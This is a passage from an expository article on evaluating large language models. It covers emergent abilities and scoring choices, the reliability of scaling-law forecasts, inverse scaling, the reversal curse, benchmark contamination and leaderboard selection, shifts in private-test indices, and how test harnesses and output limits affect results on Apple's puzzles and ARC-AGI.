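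Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score answers. Suppose that an answer is L tokens long, that all of them must be right, and that the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a correct answer is then p^L. For an answer of 50 tokens:

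| Accuracy per token | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 60% |
| 0.999 | 95% |

Steady progress on single tokens therefore looks as if the ability arrived suddenly. Small tests add to this impression because a model with a 0.5 percent success rate has about a 60 percent chance of getting nothing right on a test of 100 questions.

Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92 percent of the claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, were scored either by exact match with the right answer or by multiple choice, where a model earns a point only if it gives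 the right option the highest probability.

This explains the arithmetic jumps well, but partial credit may not be what the user needs. A model that answers 9,412 instead of 2,412 gets three of four digits right but is off by 7,000. The formula also cannot predict when a model will succeed at a task unless someone has measured p on that task and knows how it changes with size.

The reply also doesn't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can hide progress, but they noted that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long answer to be entirely right. Schaeffer's group found that LaMDA's multiple-choice jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng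 and colleagues, 2024) applied the same score to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and to the similar C-Eval, and found that performance still began to improve only after pre-training loss had fallen to a certain threshold.

Chance may account for some of the disagreement. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models with the same data and hyperparameters but different random starting points could show either a jump or a smooth trend as they were scaled up. Scale gradually raised the probability that a model would learn the skill. Developers usually train one large model of each size, so they see only one of the possible results at that size. The evidence comes from toy models and partly reinitialised language models, so we don't know how much chance matters for frontier models.

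It helps to measure accuracy on each step of an answer, because it can be predictable even when the overall score jumps. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on multi-step reasoning in Korean. Scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations of training compute, then rose abruptly. A regression fitted to the weaker models still predicted the stronger models' accuracy on every intermediate step. It failed only on the final step, perhaps because errors had accumulated.

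### How often task curves extrapolate

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39 percent), performance followed a simple function of loss closely enough to extrapolate. The other tasks showed noise, no trend, sudden jumps, decline or changes of direction.

The same task could produce differently shaped curves in different studies. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which offered more answer choices and differed in other details. Performance on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no apparent trend in a study whose models covered a narrow range of loss, but the trend appeared in a study with a wider range.

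*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports more optimistic results. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a power law in compute described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tasks, for models of up to 17 billion parameters. This is consistent with the 39 percent. Forecasts can work for chosen tasks under a controlled training recipe, but the survey of 46 tasks shows that nobody should assume they will work for a new one.

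Multiple-choice scores are particularly hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the right one (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*). A forecast has to predict how both change. If a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 20 to 30 percent and that of a tempting wrong one from 25 to 35, it has learned something but still gets the question wrong.

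*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) treats the variety of curve shapes as a major obstacle to extrapolation. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews forecasting methods, some of which replace pass-or-fail scores with finer ones. PassUntil, for instance, can detect very small probabilities of solving a problem, so it can show progress in models that would otherwise score zero.

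### Shapes of an error curve

Some error curves approach zero. In Krajewski's fits, the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of compute, and halving it three times raises a model's accuracy from 50 percent to 71, then 84, then 92. Under this formula accuracy approaches 100 percent, though no one has tested such a curve all the way to that limit.

Others level off, at least for a while. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, given one worked example, did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the next-token objective might be responsible, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, which kept the usual one-directional design, improved markedly between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters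 and rose above chance. The structural explanation was reasonable, but more scale ended the plateau without the proposed change in design.

Error can also rise with model size. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, produced 11 cases. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) sorts them by probable cause. One probable cause is that the real task resembles an easier one, which the model does instead. For example, a model asked which statement is not true may pick the one that is true, and may do so more reliably as it grows.

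*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that several of these curves reversed in larger models, so that error rose and then fell. Four tasks still got worse under the standard prompt, but worked examples or a chain of thought could change that pattern too. Even where error fell again, the largest model often did no better than the smallest, and the best was often close to chance. McKenzie and colleagues also describe the opposite reversal, in which performance improves and then declines. A trend among small models may therefore reverse in larger ones.

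Larger models still sometimes do worse than smaller ones (inverse scaling), but usually in a minority of cases. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared pairs of smaller and larger vision-language models, which take images as well as text, from four families. The larger model did worse by the study's criteria in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6 percent. On BLINK, one of the eight benchmarks, the share was 14 percent. Some comparisons involved as few as 20 questions, so a number of these cases may be noise. The result can also depend on how model size is measured. One Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 62.4 percent on BLINK, below the 66.4 percent of a 4-billion-parameter model, but it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token.

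When larger models do worse than smaller ones, the cause may simply be the length of their answers. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which models of up to 10 billion parameters beat larger ones, by 28 percentage points on average. The size of that gap isn't very informative, because selecting problems that small models win guarantees a gap in their favour. The more useful finding is that asking for short answers can reverse the ranking.

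Extra computation at answering time can also reduce accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, though the same models held their accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests. Tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize showed little of this effect, which suggests that large models and long reasoning fail for different reasons.

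Irrelevant material in the prompt makes long reasoning riskier. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. Longer answers were better on two benchmarks and worse on two others when the prompt contained no misleading material, but worse on all four when it did. Comparing answers to the same question rules out differences in question difficulty, but a model may also write more because its attempt has already gone wrong, in which case the error would cause the length.

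Training can change this behaviour, at least in one setting. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes audio models whose performance collapsed or fluctuated when they reasoned for longer. After the researchers rewarded the quality of the reasoning process and penalised needless length, accuracy rose to a peak of 77.1 percent with a chain of only 35 to 40 tokens. The decline with longer reasoning was therefore not inherent in these models' design.

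### The reversal curse: one limit followed over time

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often cannot make this inference.

"The Reversal Curse" tested GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, which no model could have seen before. It fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 30 facts that put the name first and 30 that put the description first, with 30 paraphrases of each. One description-first fact was that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. For facts like this, the 175-billion-parameter model gave the correct name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but the correct description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. For facts it had learned with the name first, it could not produce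 the name from the description.

Accuracy on reversed questions was near zero at both 350 million and 175 billion parameters, so a 500-fold increase in scale made no detectable difference. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this, because the probability the models assigned to the correct name was also no higher than for a random name. Enlarging the training set from 3,000 to 40,000 examples did not help, and neither did showing the model other facts in both orders.

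Yet the same kind of model can easily reverse a fact when the original sentence is in the prompt. A transformer can therefore compute the reversal, and the weakness is in what it learns from training text. Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but for the pairs it got right, it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each fact appeared in each order in GPT-4's training data.

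*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that not every sentence has a valid reversal. "Paris is a city" does not imply that a city is Paris, so a fair test has to use a relation with a proper inverse, such as parent and child.

The training objective is a likely cause. If text usually mentions A before B, next-token prediction teaches the model the probability of B given A, but not of A given B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) makes this argument and reports that a different fine-tuning method raised a Llama model's accuracy by about 70 percentage points on one reversal task.

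Changing the data also works. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping units such as names intact. With the same total compute, these models did far better on reversal tasks than models with standard training. Adding more ordinary text is a poor substitute, because most facts are rare even among trillions of tokens, so a model may see many of them in only one order. More data can fix a particular fact by including it in the other order, which looks like progress on the reversal curse even if the model has not learned to reverse anything.

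The latest results show that overcoming the limit does not require a new architecture. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model with a special data recipe. The model then succeeded on 50 percent of reversal tasks, compared with almost none after training on forward facts alone. They also prove that, with this recipe, even a one-layer transformer can overcome the reversal curse.

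Ma and colleagues present their recipe as a way to encourage models to learn more general rules, but *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) gives a reason for caution. It studied training methods in which a model fills in missing words, and found that models succeeded only when training required them to predict the entity that came first in the original fact. Measurements inside the models suggested that the forward and reverse versions were stored separately. So although the fixes improve the answers, the models may be learning as two separate facts what a person learns as one.

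### How to run the comparison

1. Choose at least five sizes from one model family, covering a factor of 100 or more in training compute. Fit the curve to the smaller models and keep the largest as a test. If the fit cannot predict a model that already exists, it is no basis for a claim about one that does not.

2. Hold the training data, architecture, tokenizer and later training fixed, along with the prompt and the number of tokens allowed for an answer. Keep the ratio of training tokens to parameters constant too, or fit both terms of the loss formula. Hyperparameters are the exception: tune them separately for each size, with the widest search for the smallest models. Data matter most when loss is the yardstick. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, but only if they learned from the same data.

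3. Plot task success next to a finer measure, such as the probability of the right answer or the accuracy of each step. For multiple-choice questions, include the probabilities of the wrong options. Use enough questions to distinguish a 0.5 percent success rate from zero, and repeat training with different random seeds at the sizes where that is affordable.

4. Turn the slope into a cost: the compute needed to bring the error down to an acceptable level. Calculate this for every curve that fits almost as well as the best one, and report the range. Whether a new design improves the slope is a separate comparison, with equal compute on both sides.

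5. Treat a plateau as evidence of a structural limit only if the finer measure is flat too, across a wide range of well-tuned models, and the score is neither at its maximum nor stuck because of faulty questions. Then change the prompt, the data and the objective one at a time. Word in Context would not have passed on GPT-3's chance-level scores alone. The reversal curse has a much better claim, because the probability of the right name stayed flat over a 500-fold range of sizes and changes to training then raised accuracy without any increase in size.

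## Check that a higher score is not familiarity with the test

Lower error in larger models is evidence for scaling only if those models have not simply memorized more of the test. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models in a family reproduce more of their training text word for word. If that text includes test questions, a larger model can gain more from the leak, and the gain will look like a benefit of scale.

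### How a score can rise faster than the capability

Benchmark questions and answers often appear on public websites that developers collect for pre-training. Testing a model can also leak a benchmark. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu et al., 2024) estimates that researchers exposed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks by entering them into ChatGPT when OpenAI could use the conversations for training. This does not prove that OpenAI trained on them.

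A developer can also train on close imitations of a test without using any of its questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When the researchers raised the share of Arena conversations in a small model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a benchmark drawn from Arena questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but its score on the MMLU exam did not improve. The model had become better at answering what Arena users ask, which is useful to those users but is little evidence of improvement at anything else.

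Developers can also raise their scores by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. "The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. The Arena's operators disputed several of the paper's figures. New votes after release should gradually correct a rating that was too high by luck, but a score on a fixed set of questions gets no such correction.

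Faulty questions also reward familiarity with the test. If the answer key is wrong, a model loses the point for working out the right answer but gets it for having memorized the key. A high score on faulty questions is therefore a warning sign of memorization.

### Search the training data

The usual first check is to search the training text for the test questions, for example by flagging any question that shares a run of 13 words with a training document. Only someone with access to the training data can do this, and companies rarely release theirs.

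The search also misses paraphrases and translations. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions. The model scored about as well as GPT-4, and a search for shared word sequences would not have detected the reworded questions. The search raises false alarms too, since a passage from a reading test may be online without the question that goes with it.

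Outsiders can instead show a model the start of a question and see whether it completes the wording. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model of similar size. The Qwen model could not do this for any of the problems published after its release.

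The same paper explains why reinforcement learning improved Qwen models' scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards helped. The random rewards had probably drawn out answers the models had already memorized. A model may have learned an answer without being able to recite the question, so a completion test is better at detecting familiarity than at ruling it out.

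### Write new questions of the same kind

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 primary-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Once models did well on it, people began to ask how much of their success came from memory. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems that people wrote without help from language models. The researchers matched it to GSM8K on the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved the problems.

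Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems (an early version of the paper put the largest drop at 13). Several model families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization was one cause. The models with large drops still solved many of the new problems, so they also had some real ability at arithmetic.

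A parallel test is expensive to write and hard to match exactly, and after publication it can leak like any other test. It also cannot detect all training on imitations, because a model trained on thousands of problems in the style of GSM8K will do better on GSM1k as well.

### Change the names and numbers

Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one with different names and numbers 50 times, producing 50 versions of the same 100-question test. Most models scored lower on average across these versions than on the original questions. An early Mistral model lost about 9 points, while GPT-4o lost about 0.3.

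Scores also varied between versions, by 12 points or more for some models. Chance can produce a spread of that size, although the paper presents it as a sign of fragile reasoning. If a model had an 85 percent chance of getting each question right, its best and worst scores on 50 tests of 100 questions would differ by about 16 points on average. The drop in the average score is better evidence, though different numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

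The researchers also added remarks that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In a problem about counting kiwis, for example, they mentioned that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, and some models subtracted five. Accuracy fell by up to 65 points, and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. These drops show a weakness, but they don't necessarily mean the models had seen the test, because an added distraction makes the problem harder.

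A model can also pass the names-and-numbers test by memorizing how each problem is solved. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) altered 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. The original method still worked on the simple versions but not on the hard ones, even though their wording had changed very little. On the hard versions, accuracy fell 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an early 2025 reasoning model. Some models used the old method without checking whether it still applied. The hard versions also take more work to solve, so memorization may not explain the whole drop.

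### Use questions newer than the model, or keep them secret

A model cannot have memorized questions written after its training ended. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. It found strong signs that memorization had raised some scores on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, but the best models could also solve new problems and did well on difficult competitions held in 2025.

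This check depends on knowing when training ended, which is uncertain if a developer keeps updating a model. New questions can also resemble old ones, since people who set exams reuse ideas. A new exam may be easier or harder than the last. A question is new only to models trained before it was published, so the test needs a steady supply of new ones.

A private test can stay useful longer because its owner does not publish the questions. But this makes it harder for outsiders to spot errors in them, and people who rely on the scores have to trust the owner. For example, OpenAI commissioned the original problems of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics from the research institute Epoch AI, and had access to most of the solutions. Private questions also reach the developer whenever a tester sends them to a model on the developer's own servers, so secrecy depends on what the company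 does with its logs. Even with private questions, if the owner reports scores for many versions of a model, developers can pick the version that happens to do best.

### A worked example

Suppose a company replaces an old model with a new one. The score rises from 60 to 80 percent on 500 public questions, and from 58 to 66 percent on 500 private questions of the same kind. The 20-point gain on the public questions is 12 points larger than the 8-point gain on the private ones.

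The 8-point gain is the better estimate of how much the model has improved at this kind of task. The 12-point difference suggests that something specific to the public questions also helped. The cause could be leaked answers, training on imitations of those questions, selecting among many versions of the model by public score, or memorized answers to faulty questions.

If we treat the four scores as independent, the difference also has a 95 percent margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the true difference could plausibly be from 4 to 20 points. With only 100 questions in each set, the margin would be 18 points, and chance alone could explain the result. Comparing the two models question by question would usually narrow the margin.

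The two sets must also be equally difficult. If the private questions were easier and the score on them had risen from 85 to 93 percent, the gain would still be 8 points, but the odds of a right answer would have risen by a factor of 2.3, nearly as much as the factor of 2.7 on the public questions. One way to check this is to give both sets to a model trained before the public questions existed. If it does equally well on both, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap.

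Even the 8 points may overstate the capability, because practice on a test's format can help with private questions in the same format and may be useless elsewhere. The 12/20 ratio also can't be applied to other benchmarks by taking 60 percent off the model's score.

### What audits have found

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500 in SWE-bench Verified, that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 percent of these tasks had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tests could be too narrow, requiring one way of writing the fix, or too wide, checking for things the task never asked for.

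The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 percent, are faulty. Scores above 84 percent, including those near 100 percent reported in 2026, are therefore suspicious, but they don't prove a leak, because a model can pass a faulty test without inside knowledge. A narrow test still accepts the solution its writer had in mind, and a capable model can arrive at that solution independently, for instance by following the conventions of the surrounding code. Reporting scores on the faulty and sound tasks separately would help, because a model that has really improved should gain on the sound ones.

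In July 2026 OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks. A benchmark that replaces a flawed one still needs to be checked.

Mathematics tests written by experts also contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) is part of a revision that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50 at its launch in 2025. An error in a problem does not always make the accepted answer wrong, so 42 percent is not the share of points that models wrongly lost. But if an old model was scored on the first version and a new model on the second, the difference between their scores reflects repairs to the test as well as progress in the models.

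### Artificial Analysis moves to private tests

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on several tests. Version 4.2, released in September 2026, doubled the weight on private material to 40 percent, which Artificial Analysis (2026) said would make the index harder to game. The new version also dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, because scores had become so high that the test no longer separated the best models.

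The private share rose again, to 45 percent in version 4.3 and 60 percent in version 5, which came out in late October. Tests differ in what is kept secret. For CritPt, a test of research-level physics, only the solutions are secret. This stops a model from memorizing the answers, but a developer can still practise on the questions.

The rankings also changed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from fourth to ninth, according to a second-hand report. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) gives the underlying scores. In version 4.3, the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5, Kimi was the best of this group, although its weights were not yet out, and its score of 46 was 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. IT之家 concludes that the new index removed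 gains from optimizing models for public questions.

The change in the tests is another possible explanation. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that version 5 gave 40 percent of the weight to three newly added tests. Only one of them, the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, accounts for the rise in the private share. It has 15 percent of the weight and marks code partly on whether a project's maintainers would accept it. The other 25 percent went to HLE-Diamond (a selection from Humanity's Last Exam) and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public.

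IT之家 reports that Kimi's widest gaps were on these two public tests:

| Test | Weight in v5 | Private? | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | No | 37% | Claude Opus 5.5: 68% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | No | 34% | GPT-6 Astra: 63% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Yes | 25.5% | Gemini 4 Argon: 25.7% |

Kimi's result on HLE-Diamond alone lowers its index score by 3.1 points relative to Claude Opus 5.5, and its result on Terminal-Bench-Science lowers it by 4.4 points relative to GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierCode, the private test, Kimi was about level with Gemini 4 Argon, which has a higher overall score. Kimi also came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public coding test, with 67 percent. Memorizing public questions could explain Kimi's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but it cannot explain why Kimi did so badly on HLE-Diamond, unless the leading models had memorized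 many more of them. The Terminal-Bench-Science result is more ambiguous, because the test is new and models may not have practised on anything like it.

Open-weight models were already weaker on hard tests before the change. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that in April the three best scored 34 to 36 percent on the full Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 44 percent for GPT-5.5. An index that gives more weight to hard science will move such models down whether or not its questions are secret.

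Closed models also fell in the rankings. Claude Fable 5.1 was first in version 4.2, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but in a table of version 5 scores from Google DeepMind, it had 49 points and Astra had 57. New entrants also affect ranks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon entered that table with 59 points and moved every model below it down one place, though their scores didn't change.

Even changing the grader can change a score. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the models that grade three of its tests and updated a fourth test. Most scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points although the model had not changed.

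A better check of the privacy explanation would rank the models on only the tests that versions 4.3 and 5 share, once with the old weights and once with the new. The difference would show how much of the movement in rank came from reweighting. The rest would have to come from the added or revised tests. For those, comparing scores on matched public and private questions could separate familiarity from difficulty.

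### Whether secrecy makes a test last longer

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 language benchmarks and concluded that expert curation helped them resist saturation, whereas keeping the test data private did not. Saturation and contamination are different problems, so this finding counts against Artificial Analysis' strategy less than it might seem. A test saturates when it can no longer separate the best models. That can happen because the models have memorized it, because it has too few questions to reveal small differences, or because the models have all mastered the task. For example, a private test of simple addition would saturate even if its questions never leaked, because the best models can all add.

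Their saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty of their scores:

S = exp(−(gap/SE)²), where SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)]/√n)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores and n is the number of questions. S is near 1 when the gap between the scores is small compared with the uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n, instead of by n as in an ordinary standard error, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the results.

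If the top model scores 92 percent on 1,000 questions and the fifth scores 88, S is 0.75, which the study counts as high saturation. With the ordinary standard error, S would be about 0.0001, because 1,000 questions are enough to detect a 4-point gap. The study rated 29 of the 60 benchmarks as having high or very high saturation. When the researchers used n instead of its square root, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but only 18 percent stayed in the same category, so the order is more reliable than the count of 29. The index also doesn't measure how close the scores are to the maximum, so it can be high even when every leading model scores 30 percent.

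The finding on privacy comes from only four private benchmarks. Even if secrecy halved the rate of saturation, from 48 percent to 24, there would be a one-in-four chance that at least two of the four were saturated, which would make them look no better than the public ones. So the study cannot rule out a large benefit from secrecy. But it does show that a private test can saturate, which is a good reason not to rely on secrecy alone.

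The evidence for expert curation is somewhat stronger, but age complicates the comparison. Older benchmarks were more often saturated (55 percent of those over five years old versus 43 percent of those under two), though this trend was not statistically significant on its own, and crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average. Expert-written benchmarks were still less saturated at similar ages, but the study did not randomly assign who wrote each benchmark, and experts may simply write harder questions.

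Making a test harder may not keep it useful for long. Humanity's Last Exam was meant to be very hard for AI, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the leading models gained 30 percentage points on it in one year. In the benchmark study, larger tests were consistently less saturated, since more questions can reveal smaller differences between models. But more questions would not correct for leaked answers. If every model has memorized the same tenth of a test, adding questions that leaked at the same rate only measures the inflated scores more precisely.

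## Separate the model from the conditions of the test

A model's score can vary widely depending on how the tester runs the test, even on questions the model has never seen, and some conditions make a capable model look limited. If the right answer takes 5,000 tokens to write out and the tester allows 4,000, the model fails every time, however well it understands the problem. When the software drops the oldest part of a long conversation, the model loses facts it had already worked out and may repeat its early mistakes.

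Other conditions make a weak model look strong. A model that can't multiply large numbers will get the right answers with a calculator. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in five has about an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, so a harness that checks answers and allows ten attempts raises its score from 20 percent to about 89 percent. Users of the whole system benefit from that gain, but it doesn't measure what the model can do unaided.

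### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which claimed to have found a limit in reasoning models. They tested the models on four puzzles that a tester can make harder in small steps. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two involved swapping checkers and restacking blocks. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

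On the easiest versions, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to reason less, although they had tokens left. Putting the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt hardly helped.

Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short comment he wrote with the help of the AI model Claude. He pointed out that Tower of Hanoi with n disks needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. At about ten tokens per move, that solution would take about 330,000 tokens, five times the 64,000 that the models could use. He also noted that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so models had scored zero on impossible puzzles. When he asked instead for a program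 that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models wrote one.

The objection about River Crossing fully explains the failures on the impossible puzzles, but the objection about output length explains much less. At ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to list the solution for 12 disks, yet the models were already failing at about eight disks, where the solution takes only 2,550 tokens. A small, steady error rate would explain the collapse better. If a model gets each move right 99 percent of the time, its chance of a flawless solution is 28 percent with seven disks, 8 percent with eight and 0.003 percent with ten. The score collapses even though the model is no worse at any single move, just as all-or-nothing scoring made arithmetic ability seem to appear suddenly in larger models.

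Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the two disputed puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Even when they let the model solve Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the pressure on output length, it still failed at around eight disks. By contrast, it solved solvable versions of River Crossing with more than 100 pairs. But these large versions take almost no planning. Six or more pairs need a boat that holds at least four people, and with such a boat, two pairs can always cross and one pair return until everyone is across. For 100 pairs, this simple routine takes 197 crossings.

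The River Crossing result doesn't show a general collapse, but part of the Tower of Hanoi result still holds. The reasoning models of 2025 could state the algorithm and turn it into a program, but they could not reliably carry out hundreds of dependent steps themselves, without running a program. These experiments don't show whether larger models of the same design would do better, or how the models of late 2026 perform.

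### What the ARC-AGI puzzles test

The ARC-AGI series gives a longer record of how much the conditions matter. It began with the AI researcher François Chollet. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. A chess program that has played millions of games will beat a child who learned the rules this morning, but the child may well learn more efficiently.

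*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, and none requires language or any knowledge beyond what small children have, such as the idea of an object. Two people who took the private test scored 97 and 98 percent.

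Larger base models made almost no progress on it. In a December 2024 post about OpenAI's reasoning model o3, Chollet reported that GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. o3 then scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent when it could use 172 times as much computation. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, base models still did poorly in March 2026, though its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives no figures for them.

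Narrow scaling didn't fix this failure, but a change of training method did. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice tasks, so familiarity with the format may have contributed. Size doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations had reached about 20 percent in 2020, and a recursive network with only 7 million parameters later reached 45 percent.

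ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the rules more complicated, so that a task takes a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. When the benchmark came out in March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported that language models without reasoning scored 0 percent and reasoning systems scored in the single-digit percentages. eWeek reported that DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 0.3 percent.

By the end of that year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro could solve 31 percent of the tasks at a cost of $0.81 each. The company Poetiq then built a harness that made the model refine its solutions repeatedly, using feedback on each attempt. Chollet and colleagues confirmed that this raised the same model's score to 54 percent, at $31 per task, or 38 times the cost. By July 2026, such a harness was no longer necessary to score well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude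 Opus 5 scored 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1.

Some of this progress may have come from practice on similar puzzles. While solving a task, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC-AGI uses this colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. Chollet and colleagues think this suggests that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, though they cannot tell how much it helped.

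### Games without instructions

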